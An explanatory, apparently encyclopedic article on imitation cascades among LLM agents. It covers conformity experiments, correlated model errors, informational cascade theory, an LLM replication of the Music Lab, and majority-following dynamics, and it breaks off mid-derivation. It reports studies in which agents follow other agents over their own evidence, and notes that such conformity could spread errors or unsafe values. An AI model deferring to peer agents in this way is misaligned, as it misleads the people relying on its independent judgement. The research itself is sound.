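# Imitation cascades and recursive feedback among AI agents

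## How AI agents come to read one another, and when agreement counts as imitation

An imitation cascade is a run of choices in which later choosers rely more on earlier choices than on their own evidence, so each choice strengthens the signal for the next chooser. Social scientists have long studied cascades among people, in fashions, bank panics and the popularity of songs. Cascades can also arise among AI agents, programs built on large language models, because these agents increasingly take in what other agents have chosen, written or built. Chance differences in the first few choices can then determine what a large group does, and one agent's mistake can spread to many others. But agents can also agree without any contact, because they run on the same model or on models with similar training. Much of the difficulty in studying cascades among agents is distinguishing this kind of agreement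 from imitation.

### What an agent takes in

A large language model (LLM) produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It works only from what training has fixed in its parameters and from its context, which Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines as all the tokens present when the model generates its output. The prompt is the part of the context that someone writes in advance to set the task and the rules. The rest builds up during the work, from search results, files, messages and tool output.

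Anthropic defines LLM agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The model names an action, such as opening a file, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the model's context. The model then names the next action. Long jobs overflow the context, so agents write notes to a file and read them back later. A lead agent may also hand parts of the job to sub-agents, each of which returns a summary of perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. The lead agent's context then contains the sub-agents' conclusions alongside its own instructions and evidence, but little of the work behind those conclusions.

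A social signal is whatever an agent sees of other agents, and some signals reveal much more than others. The simplest is a count. A coding agent choosing between two software libraries may see how many times each has been downloaded, and other agents may have made some of those downloads. Listeners in a well-known experiment on songs also saw download counts. A list of opinions reveals more. On a panel of agents that checks insurance claims for fraud, the last agent to vote may see every earlier verdict. Two agents arranging a call for their owners each see only the other's choice, such as which video service it proposes.

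People sometimes carry text from one AI system to another themselves. United Nations University's *The Invisible Handshake*, an essay by Tshilidzi Marwala, describes users who paste one system's summary into another for a second opinion. Marwala argues that the second system builds on the framing it receives instead of scrutinising it, and that the user then mistakes the result for independent confirmation. The essay includes no measurements, but the practice is familiar.

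Agents that plan a project in a group chat read a whole conversation. In the experiments of *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), agents held a private belief and watched a group discuss it. Some prompts also told them that the others seemed supportive, or gave them the goal of fitting in. For three of the eight models, the conversation alone was enough to produce conformity more than 83% of the time, even after the experimenters removed both the statement about support and the goal.

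The last kind of signal is a shared record of work. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini had 16 Claude agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. The agents had no chat channel. Each started with an empty context, read the progress files in a common repository, merged the others' changes and added its own.

### Herding and cascades

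A cascade needs a closed loop in which an agent sees a social signal, responds with a choice, an answer or a piece of work, and that response becomes part of what the next agent sees. Suppose agents choose one after another between library A and library B, with a running tally on display. The first two pick A for no good reason. The third has slightly better evidence for B but picks A because the tally is two to nil. The fourth sees a tally of three to nil. As more agents pick A, the tally looks like stronger evidence for A, although the later choices add hardly any information about the libraries.

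Herding means shifting a choice towards what others chose, and it takes only the first two steps. In a classic case, Solomon Asch's 1951 line-judging experiments, actors gave the same wrong answer one after another, and subjects went along with them 32% of the time. The actors followed a script, so a subject's answer did not change what anyone saw afterwards. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) measured conformity to a group in twelve models on nine tasks. The six models that did best alone, with an average success rate of at least 70%, conformed in 10.4% of cases. Each model tended to conform most on the hardest tasks.

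A rate like 10.4% does not show whether a cascade would follow if the answers were fed back to the agents. If agents follow a majority only weakly, their own evidence can keep pulling the group back to what its members would choose alone, but if they follow it strongly, an early lead can grow. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), a report from the Australian Gradient Institute, describes such growth as a risk, with pressure on the remaining agents increasing as more agents agree and do so more confidently. Voting offers no protection if agents can see one another's votes, and the risk is greater where they have no ground truth to check against.

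### Agreement without contact

Carlini's compiler team shows how easily a common cause can be mistaken for imitation. When the 16 agents turned to compiling the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini explains that the kernel was one giant task, and every agent got stuck at the same point in it. Once a new test let the agents work on bugs in different files, they could make progress in parallel again. From the repository alone, the duplicated fixes could have looked like imitation, because each agent could read the others' work.

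Shared training can produce the same effect across many tasks. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended questions from real users to more than 70 models and analysed 25 of the models in detail. Each model answered each question 50 times. The researchers converted the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings, and scored their similarity, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. None of the models had seen another's answers. The causes remain unclear, though Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data pipelines or training on text that other models wrote.

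How striking these scores are depends on the comparison. Answers to unrelated questions score between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues describe that figure as "not a matched baseline". *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter baseline, comparing answers to the same question that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs score about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them pass 0.8. The original pairs pass 0.8 two to three times as often, so the effect remains but is smaller than the first comparison suggested. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 time metaphors, and 80.5% of them included a river. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither team had a usable set of human answers to the same questions.

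*Large language models are homogeneously creative* (Wenger and Kenett, 2026) compares models' answers with people's. Duke University's *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same* says the study used three standard creativity tasks. The models' answers resembled one another far more than people's answers did, even after controlling for confounding variables. This comparison is better evidence that the models' answers are unusually alike than any similarity score by itself.

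Models' answers also seem to be growing more alike. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, another Duke study, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) gathered answers from 69 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, and could use 68 of them in one test and 67 in the other. One test asks for unusual uses of everyday objects such as a shoe or a hammer. On that test, the average distance between models from different providers (1 minus their similarity) fell from about 0.50 in the earliest group of releases to below 0.40 in the latest. On the 100 questions from *Artificial Hivemind*, it fell much less, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Each model answered each question only once, and Patel and colleagues cannot separate the possible causes, which include distillation, the training of one model on another's output. Distillation does let one model influence another, but it does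 so during training, before the models are asked the question. It also differs from semantic collapse, in which a group of models expresses a narrowing range of meanings while its vocabulary keeps growing.

Models use similar metaphors and also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, especially if both were accurate overall. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because any sensible forecasters will err in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

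### How many opinions a group is worth

Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that agreement among several reviewers is not reliable evidence when they share blind spots, because a shared failure looks exactly like successful corroboration. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) gives a statistical way to measure this loss, by showing that a set of dependent sources is only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones.

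The usual formula follows from the variance of an average, as *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out for votes. Take n opinions, each with variance v, and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them. Their average has variance v(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n. The average of k independent opinions would have variance v / k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the effective number of independent opinions:

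n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number of agents is n when ρ = 0 and 1 when ρ = 1. For 100 agents with a correlation of 0.3, it is 100 / 30.7, or about 3.3. Adding agents barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. With the same correlation, it is still only about 3.3 for a thousand agents.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual weaknesses would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.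 The difficulty of the items explained little of the shortfall. Taking only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93. The correlation was higher still in *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), where three separate LLM trading calls had a correlation of 0.96 and were worth 1.03 votes.

The formula describes the variance of an average and can be misleading when applied to majority votes. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) considers agents that all copy one common verdict with probability ρ and otherwise vote independently. With 101 agents, each right 60% of the time, and ρ = 0.3, the group is no better than one agent in 30% of cases but casts 101 independent votes in the other 70%. Overall, the majority is right about 87% of the time, compared with 65% for three independent voters. The accuracy gained by majority voting therefore depends on the pattern of dependence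 as well as the average correlation.

### The independent baseline

Researchers also can't tell from the effective number where a correlation comes from. Kohli calls the judges' shared errors "herding," although no judge saw another's vote. A correlation of 0.3 among agents in a group chat might have been 0.3 before any of them read a message. To call agreement imitation, a researcher needs a baseline in which the same agents do the same task without seeing one another's output. The task must be the same because conformity varies with difficulty. If 90 of 100 agents choose A when shown a tally and 85 choose A without one, the tally has moved a net five agents.

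Even a matched first answer may not be enough to identify imitation, because models can change their answers without being influenced by a peer. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight models of up to 9 billion parameters revise a stated probability after reading a peer's estimate. Some updates overshot the peer's figure or moved away from it, which would not happen if the models simply averaged the two figures. In simulations based on these measurements, where the group ended up depended largely on each model's own drift and the wording of the messages, and almost not at all on which agents were connected. Agents that all drift the same way will converge whether or not they influence one another. One way to control for this is to ask each agent to reconsider its answer without showing it a peer's.

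Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, ran a control of this sort for long conversations. Each group consisted of eight copies of one model, identical except for a private briefing. After 30 rounds discussing a budget, the copies' answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire had shifted about 0.9 points more, summed over five traits, than those of copies with the same briefings but no conversation. Copies that wrote alone, using the same number of model calls, showed about three quarters of this extra shift. The remaining difference between talking and writing alone was 0.23 points in one scenario and 0.20 in the other, and neither was statistically significant with eight social and five solitary runs. Zheng and colleagues also count each group of eight as a single observation, because agents that have talked to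 one another are no longer independent.

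## Choosing one after another with earlier choices on display

Agents that choose in turn and see earlier choices can agree on the wrong option, even when their evidence is independent and each reasons perfectly. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) calculated how often this happens in a simple model. Its exact odds are a useful reference point for experiments on people and LLM agents, although the model is not about AI.

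### The informational cascade

One of two options, A or B, is better, and at the start each is equally likely to be the better one. Each agent receives a private signal, which is evidence that no other agent sees. The signal points to the better option with probability p, which is above 1/2 and the same for every agent. Agents choose one at a time, seeing all the earlier choices but none of the earlier signals. Each agent aims only to choose correctly, and tosses a coin if its evidence is evenly balanced.

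Suppose that A is better and p = 2/3. The first agent has only its own signal, so it chooses A with probability 2/3. The second agent can infer the first agent's signal from its choice. If its own signal agrees, it makes the same choice. If not, the two signals cancel out and it tosses a coin. Both agents therefore choose A with probability 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9. Both choose B with probability 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9. They make different choices in the remaining 2/9 of cases.

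If the first two agents both choose A, the third sees a sequence that has probability 5/9 if A is better and 2/9 if B is better, so the odds are 5 to 2 in favour of A. A private signal for B carries odds of 2 to 1 the other way, which only lowers the overall odds to 5 to 4, so the third agent chooses A whatever its signal. Its choice therefore gives the fourth agent no new information, and the fourth and all later agents are in the same position as the third. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade, meaning that an agent's choice no longer depends on its private signal. This definition is stricter than that of an imitation cascade, in which agents may still give their own evidence some weight.

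If the first two agents split, the third can tell that their signals were opposed, and it starts afresh as if it were the first. Each new pair of agents then has the same chances of 5/9, 2/9 and 2/9. After ten agents, the probability that no cascade has begun is (2/9)⁵, or about 1 in 1,800. A right cascade is two and a half times as likely as a wrong one at every attempt, so in the long run the probabilities are 5/7 and 2/7. For any p, the long-run probability of a right cascade is

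p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

Seeing earlier choices hardly helps. An agent choosing alone is right with probability p. When p = 2/3, that agent is wrong 1/3 of the time, and an agent far down the line is wrong 2/7 of the time. The majority of 101 agents choosing without seeing one another would be wrong less than once in a thousand. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, measure how much of the gap between p and certainty agents close by watching one another. The share is always below half, and at p = 2/3 it is only a seventh. Agents with weak signals gain almost nothing. At p = 0.55, those late in the line are right 56.6% of the time.

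The outcome also depends on the order of the signals. If the first four signals are A, A, B, B, everyone ends up choosing A, while the same four in the order B, B, A, A lead everyone to choose B.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) independently reached a similar result. In its model, agents choose a point between 0 and 1, and only one exact point pays anything. Some agents have no signal, and those that have one can't tell whether it is exactly right or pure noise. An earlier agent's choice might be exactly right, so copying it is better than choosing a point close by. This payoff rule matters because, as the 2021 survey explains, cascades usually don't form when agents can choose from a continuous range, since even a small adjustment reveals something about an agent's evidence. By the same logic, agents that each publish a probability reveal more of what they know than agents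 that each publish a yes or a no.

### Why these cascades break easily

An informational cascade can last for ever if nothing disturbs it, but a little new public evidence can break it. At p = 2/3, the odds after a million choices of A are still only 5 to 2 in favour of A, because every choice after the second was uninformative. If new public evidence for B is as reliable as one agent's private signal, the odds fall to 5 to 4. An agent whose own signal also points to B then has odds of 8 to 5 in favour of B, so it chooses B, and choices start to carry information again. Even a weaker public signal is enough, provided it is right more than 5/9 of the time.

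Conformity is much harder to undo when it has other causes, such as punishment for deviants or a shared gain from using the same product, because each new follower then makes the behaviour more robust. Bikhchandani and colleagues also calculated how much occasional public signals help. At p = 0.75, a right cascade is under way by the thousandth agent 81% of the time if no public information arrives. One public signal per thousand agents, on average, raises this to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%.

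An agent with better evidence than the rest can also break a cascade, but only if it chooses late. If the first agent's signal is even slightly more reliable than the others', the second agent defers to it, everyone else follows, and all the choices reflect only that first signal. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of the ancient Hebrews, voted from most junior to most senior. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that this order limits the undue influence of senior judges.

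All this assumes that agents know how little evidence a long run of identical choices provides. An agent that mistook ten choices of A for ten independent signals would put the odds at 1,024 to 1 in favor of A, and one new piece of evidence would not change its choice. How LLM agents interpret earlier choices therefore affects how often they fall into a cascade and how hard it is to get them out.

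### Whether LLM agents reason this way

Jain and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents*, built agents that do reason this way, but the reasoning happens outside the language model. The LLM reduces a text to a simple observation, such as whether a post contains hate speech. A separate program then combines that observation with the earlier agents' choices by Bayes' rule and picks the action. They prove that a sequence of these agents will herd after a finite number of choices, with probability 1, even if each agent passes its observations on to the next few. In one example, agents built on the model Mixtral-8x7B had to identify a user who spread hate speech. Their observations were right 80% of the time, but in one of the two runs that the paper plots, the agents settled on the wrong answer. The theorem would hold for any source of noisy observations, so it is little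 evidence of what a language model itself does with a list of earlier choices.

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) tested how nine LLMs choose after seeing others' choices. In each trial, a model played a doctor, a defence lawyer or an investment analyst, and received one private signal plus the choices of one to three advisers. The prompt gave each source's reliability as 66.7% in the medical task, 55% in the legal task and 70% in the investment task. When the evidence favoured one option, the models chose it at least 85% of the time on average. When the evidence was exactly balanced, they followed their private signal in 54% of medical cases, 61% of investment cases and 40% of legal cases, with wide variation.

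How agents break these ties greatly affects the probability of a wrong cascade. The 1992 model assumes they toss a coin, which gives a long-run probability of 2/7 at p = 2/3. If they always followed their own signal, the first two choices would reveal both signals, and the probability would fall to 1/5. If they always followed the earlier choice, the second agent would copy the first, everyone would rely on one signal, and the probability would rise to 1/3.

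The researchers also estimated how much weight the models gave to each source, where 1 is the weight that Bayes' rule prescribes. In the legal task, the models gave the advisers' choices a weight of about 1.55 and the private signal 0.81. The weights were 0.66 and 0.57 in the medical task, and 0.71 and 0.85 in the investment task. Whether the advisers were people or AIs made no difference. The models relied most on the advisers in the legal task, where the signals were weakest and the advisers' choices therefore carried the least information. However, each level of signal reliability was paired with a different scenario, so the legal setting itself may explain some of the difference. The experimenters also supplied the advisers' choices, so no model saw another model's answer.

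LLMs seem to herd less than people do when their private evidence is clearer. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) reran a classic herding experiment originally run with financial-market professionals. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that the LLMs followed their private signal 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. Cascades appeared in 0% to 9% of the LLMs' decisions and in roughly 20% of the professionals'. Hansen and Lee could still induce herding by changing the experimental settings.

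### The Music Lab

Outside the laboratory, evidence rarely comes with a stated probability of being right, and often there is no right answer. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) examined cascades of taste in an online music market called the Music Lab. Its 14,341 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. In each of two experiments, the researchers divided participants among nine parallel copies of the market, or "worlds". In the eight influence worlds, participants saw how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. The ninth, independent world showed no counts. All counts started at zero and the worlds had no contact with one another, so a song's quality could not explain why it did well in one influence world and badly in another.

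Showing the download counts made the songs' success more unequal and harder to predict. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did poorly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, which listed songs in order of downloads, than in the first, which arranged them in a random grid.

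The order of the list makes the second experiment hard to interpret, because people tend to click on whatever is at the top. *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends* (2021) reviews later attempts to separate the effect of position from that of social influence. In one, Hogg and Lerman found that a song's or story's position had twice as much impact as social influence. A laboratory version of the Music Lab found no effect of social influence, but an experimenter supervised its participants, whereas most people choose music unsupervised.

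Early luck did not always last. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, inverted the true popularity of the songs in a market with 12,207 participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the best songs eventually recovered. Van de Rijt later reanalysed the original Music Lab data and found that popularity came to match the songs' independent appeal more closely as downloads accumulated. The 1992 model rules out such self-correction unless new information arrives, because choices within an informational cascade add none. Music Lab participants heard a song before downloading it, so their own taste still affected the decision and each download continued to reveal something about the song.

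### The same experiment with LLM agents

In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated the Music Lab experiment with 168,480 LLM agents. They generated 48 new songs, so that neither the songs nor their reputations could have been in any model's training data, and presented each one as a title and lyrics. The agents ran on 13 models, and all the agents in a population used the same model. Each agent had a short persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres.

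Each agent saw all 48 song titles and picked four. It then read the lyrics of only those four songs and answered yes or no to recommending each one. Every yes added one to that song's count before the next agent's turn.

Each model had 17 worlds. One was an independent world of 1,440 agents, who saw no counts and read the titles in random order. It is the baseline for the other sixteen worlds, which had 720 agents each. In the eight weak-influence worlds, agents saw the current counts both when they picked songs and when they judged them, but the titles were still in random order. The eight strong-influence worlds listed the songs from most to least recommended, and the prompt stated this order.

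Hashemi and colleagues used three main measures. The first two start from a song's market share, which is its fraction of all the recommendations in its world.

The first is divergence from the baseline, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each song's share in the influence world is multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio between that share and its baseline share, and the results are added up. The divergence is zero if the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they move apart. With only two songs, a shift from 50/50 in the baseline to 90/10 under influence gives a divergence of 0.37. The researchers first added half a recommendation to every song's total, because a song with none in the baseline would otherwise make the result infinite.

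The second measure, unpredictability, is the average difference in a song's share between two influence worlds, taken over all 28 pairs of the eight worlds and then over all 48 songs. A population can diverge far from its baseline and still be predictable if the counts push every world in the same direction. High unpredictability means the outcome depends on each world's own history.

To measure self-correction, Hashemi and colleagues applied Van de Rijt's method. They split the recommendations in each influence world into an earlier and a later half, ranked the songs by recommendations within each half, and correlated each ranking with the baseline ranking. If the correlation is higher in the later half, agents' choices are returning towards what they would choose independently.

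### Results by condition and type of model

Every model diverged from its baseline under both kinds of influence. On average, the models diverged about nine times as far as people did in the Music Lab under weak influence and four times as far under strong influence. Under weak influence, the eight non-reasoning models diverged 2.4 times as far as the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Under strong influence, the ratio was 3.2. GPT-5 came close to the human level under strong influence, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, diverged more than eight times as far as people did. Listing songs by popularity increased the divergence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6.

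The worlds also differed greatly from one another. For non-reasoning models under strong influence, unpredictability averaged 0.0292 across the 48 songs. At that level, about 70% of the recommendations in one world would have to move to other songs to reproduce the shares in another, compared with about 7% for two random halves of the independent world. Reasoning models were roughly half as unpredictable as non-reasoning ones. Under weak influence, all 13 models were more unpredictable than people, but under strong influence GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly less so.

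The figures below are averages. The first column gives the correlation between songs' shares under influence and their baseline shares, and the second gives the correlation between shares among the first 30 agents and shares among all later ones. The last gives the increase in the Gini coefficient caused by influence. The coefficient measures inequality and is zero when all songs have equal shares and approaches 1 when one song has the entire share.

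| Population and influence | Match with baseline | First 30 and later agents | Rise in Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, weak | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| People, strong | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| Reasoning models, weak | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Reasoning models, strong | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| Non-reasoning models, weak | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 |
| Non-reasoning models, strong | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.44 |

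Influence explains only part of the high correlations between early and later agents. The first 30 agents run on the same model as the rest, so they would predict later choices fairly well even if no agent saw any counts. But without influence, 30 agents should be a worse guide than a baseline of 1,440. They were a better guide for 12 of the 13 models under weak influence and for all 13 under strong influence. In the most extreme case, Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, the first 30 agents had a correlation of 0.998 with later shares, while the baseline's correlation with shares under influence was only 0.118.

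LLM agents differ most clearly from people in self-correction. In the Music Lab, 15 of the 16 influence worlds moved towards the independent ranking over time. The average correlation with that ranking rose from 0.633 in the first half to 0.773 in the second under weak influence, and from 0.575 to 0.660 under strong influence. Among LLM agents, some worlds moved towards the baseline and others away from it, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. Hashemi and colleagues call such persistent departures from the baseline "runaway cascades".

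A change near zero is more worrying, however, for models like Gemma 3 4B, which had almost everything to correct, than for models that stayed close to their baselines. GPT-5's shares under strong influence, for example, already had a correlation of 0.815 with its baseline, which left less to correct.

Models with higher scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks, herded less. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, where it narrowly missed statistical significance. Unpredictability relative to the baseline also fell as scores rose, with correlations of about −0.7 in both conditions. Reasoning models had much higher scores on average (32.0 against 11.4), so the effects of reasoning and general capability are hard to separate. A few models break the pattern.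 Under strong influence, GPT-5 nano, a reasoning model with a score of 19, had a correlation of only 0.389 with its baseline, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a non-reasoning model with a score of 24, had a correlation of 0.674. This suggests that capability may matter apart from reasoning, but the comparison covers only two models.

Models stronger than these 13 were already in use when the study appeared. If the trend continues, they should herd less on a task this simple. But lower susceptibility did not guarantee correction among the tested models. Hashemi and colleagues also expect that harder tasks, conversation or rewards for agreement could make cascades more likely again.

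### How far the human comparison holds

Hashemi and colleagues rightly treat the Music Lab as a rough benchmark. They did not run their own version with people, and their agents did a different task from the Music Lab participants. The participants listened to songs and downloaded them for personal use, while the agents read lyrics of about 150 words and said whether they would recommend a song to others. Other people's approval is arguably a better reason to recommend a song than to download it, so some of what looks like greater susceptibility among the agents could come from the wording of the question.

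Agents also had to pick exactly four songs, while Music Lab participants could sample as many as they liked. Four is a realistic number, since those participants sampled 3.8 and 3.6 songs on average in the two experiments. But the agents chose from titles alone. A title is very weak evidence about a song, so a perfectly rational agent would use the counts to decide which lyrics to read. When the researchers let agents pick 12 songs, the average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, and it fell for every model. Unpredictability fell only from 0.0239 to 0.0201. The narrow selection therefore explains part of the divergence, but the worlds still developed very differently when agents picked 12 songs.

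The strength of private signals may also explain why Hansen and Lee found so little herding. Their LLMs had an explicit signal to weigh against the crowd's choices, while agents in the song experiment had only a song's title at the first stage. The two results are compatible if LLM agents follow clear evidence of their own and rely on popularity when they lack it. The heavy reliance on advisers in the legal task also fits this explanation.

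Position in the list, which complicates the results of the original Music Lab, seems to affect LLMs less than people. In the independent world, where titles were listed in random order, most models picked songs from all positions about equally often, though Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini modestly preferred the top. People strongly favoured the top. Some of the human herding under strong influence is therefore probably a response to position, and people and LLMs may differ more in their response to the counts alone than the measured gap between them. This assumes that LLMs do not favour the top more strongly when counts are on display. Hashemi and colleagues suggest checking this by listing the least popular songs first. Under weak influence, the order was random for every agent, so those results avoid the problem for LLMs.

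A more basic objection is that displaying counts creates the herding. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of experiments on groups of LLMs, criticises an earlier study that showed a model how many peers had chosen each answer. The peers did not exist, and the prompt made the purpose of the experiment easy to guess. When a round-table discussion replaced the counts, herding weakened, and in some configurations it disappeared. The audit concludes that the original herd effect was probably an artefact of the method. Hashemi and colleagues used counts of real choices by earlier agents, so the criticism about invented peers does not apply to them. Their experiment might still have been easy to guess, since a model could recognise a famous experiment. But the round table also made the others' opinions harder to read, so the weaker herding does not show that counts have no effect, and agents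 do see explicit counts when they choose software packages or products.

Each LLM population also consisted of one model with different personas, which did not make its tastes as varied as people's. Even without counts, the average Gini coefficient was 0.446 for the LLMs and 0.187 for the Music Lab participants. The experiment did not test mixtures of models, which might behave differently because agents that respond less to the counts could keep adding independent judgements, much as a well-informed latecomer can break an informational cascade.

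Finally, each influence world ended after 720 agents, and a cascade that had not corrected itself by then might have done so later. In van de Rijt's explanation, cascades correct themselves only if independent preferences are strong relative to social influence. Self-correction therefore depends heavily on the majority force, which is how steeply an agent's chance of choosing an option rises with that option's lead. The number of agents also matters, and results for very large populations conflict. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) offers a way to study longer sequences without running them in full. Its agents decided whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. By measuring how a single agent responded to different numbers of sharers, the researchers could predict how far posts spread in full simulations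 and how many initial sharers it took to set off a large cascade. Predictions based on responses that ignored the number of sharers failed. If the method carries over to songs, measuring each model's response to the counts would help show which of the uncorrected worlds were only slow to recover.

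## Following a majority that every agent can see

Agents in the song experiment chose once and could not change their minds. In many groups, however, agents return to the same question repeatedly and can see where all the others currently stand, so no one moves first or last. The group's behavior depends on how an agent responds to the current split of opinion, which researchers can measure by showing one agent many different splits. They can then calculate whether a majority will grow or shrink, and whether a group can get stuck on an option that its members would normally reject.

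### Agents with a list of everyone's opinions

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, had agents choose between two opinions, with no reason to prefer either. Each agent started with one at random. At each step, a program picked an agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents' current opinions and asked for its own. In simulations with 50 agents, each agent had about ten turns. Agents using Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous in all 20 simulations, while those using Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

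In 2026 the same team, with two new members, repeated the procedure with meaningful opinions. The follow-up covered nine models and 100 pairs of opposing positions, such as "pro-immigration" and "anti-immigration". Six pairs were everyday preferences, such as pizza and pasta. Most experiments used groups of 50 agents. Each agent's prompt listed the other 49 agents and their opinions, with no other information about the topic, and included an instruction to reply only with the opinion it wanted to support. The agents' names and the order of the list were randomised at every step, so no agent could gain a reputation and no opinion could benefit from its place in the list. If a reply matched neither opinion, the agent kept its old one. Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, reports that the follow-up was motivated by a concern that the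 same behaviour that helps agents coordinate may also lead them to adopt unsafe values.

### The response curve

The collective opinion, m, is the share of agents holding option A minus the share holding option B. It runs from −1, when everyone holds B, to +1, when everyone holds A. If 35 of 50 agents hold A and 15 hold B, m is 0.4. P(m) is the probability that an agent chooses A when it sees that split. In the follow-up, this probability followed the curve

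P(m) = ½[tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to +1 and equals zero at zero. Adding 1 and halving the result turns it into a probability. The majority force, β, sets the steepness of the curve. The intrinsic bias, h, is the model's own lean, positive towards A and negative towards B.

Under this curve, an agent's odds of choosing A are e^(2β(m + h)) to 1. With β = 2, every rise of 0.1 in m multiplies the odds by about 1.5. With β = 0, the odds are even, whatever the others think. The lean h is on the same scale as m, and the odds are also even when m = −h. For example, a 55-to-45 majority for B cancels a lean of 0.1 towards A.

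De Marzo and colleagues had used the same curve without h, since nothing favoured either opinion in their first experiment. It fitted nine of the ten models they measured, all except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which tended to go against small majorities. In physics, the formula describes magnets, where each atom behaves like a tiny magnet that points up or down and tends to line up with the average of the rest. Models of binary opinions often borrow this picture, according to *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field. An external magnetic field, which favours one direction, corresponds to h.

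### When a majority against the lean can last

Suppose that the current split is m. The next agent to reply chooses A, which counts as +1, with probability P(m), and otherwise chooses B, which counts as −1. Its reply therefore averages 2P(m) − 1, and this equals tanh(β(m + h)). The reply replaces the old opinion of an agent picked at random, and that opinion averages m. So A tends to gain support if tanh(β(m + h)) is greater than m, and to lose support if it is smaller. The group is in a steady state when the two are equal:

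m = tanh(β(m + h))

If β is 1 or less and the agents have any lean, this equation has only one solution. It lies on the side of their lean, and the group drifts there from any starting point. If β is above 1 and the lean is weak enough, there are three solutions. One is a stable majority for the option the agents favour, and another is a stable majority for the option they don't. The third is a tipping point between them, and the group moves away from it towards the stable majority on whichever side it starts.

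Take a lean towards A. As it gets stronger, the stable majority for B and the tipping point move towards each other until they merge and disappear. When they merge, the curve tanh(β(m + h)) just touches the straight line m, so both have a slope of 1. The slope of the curve is β(1 − tanh²(β(m + h))), which at a steady state is β(1 − m²). Setting this to 1 gives m = −√(1 − 1/β). Putting that value into the steady-state equation and solving for h gives the strongest lean that a contrary majority can withstand:

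|h| = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β)·artanh √(1 − 1/β)

Here artanh is the inverse of tanh, and |h| is the strength of the lean, whichever option it favours.

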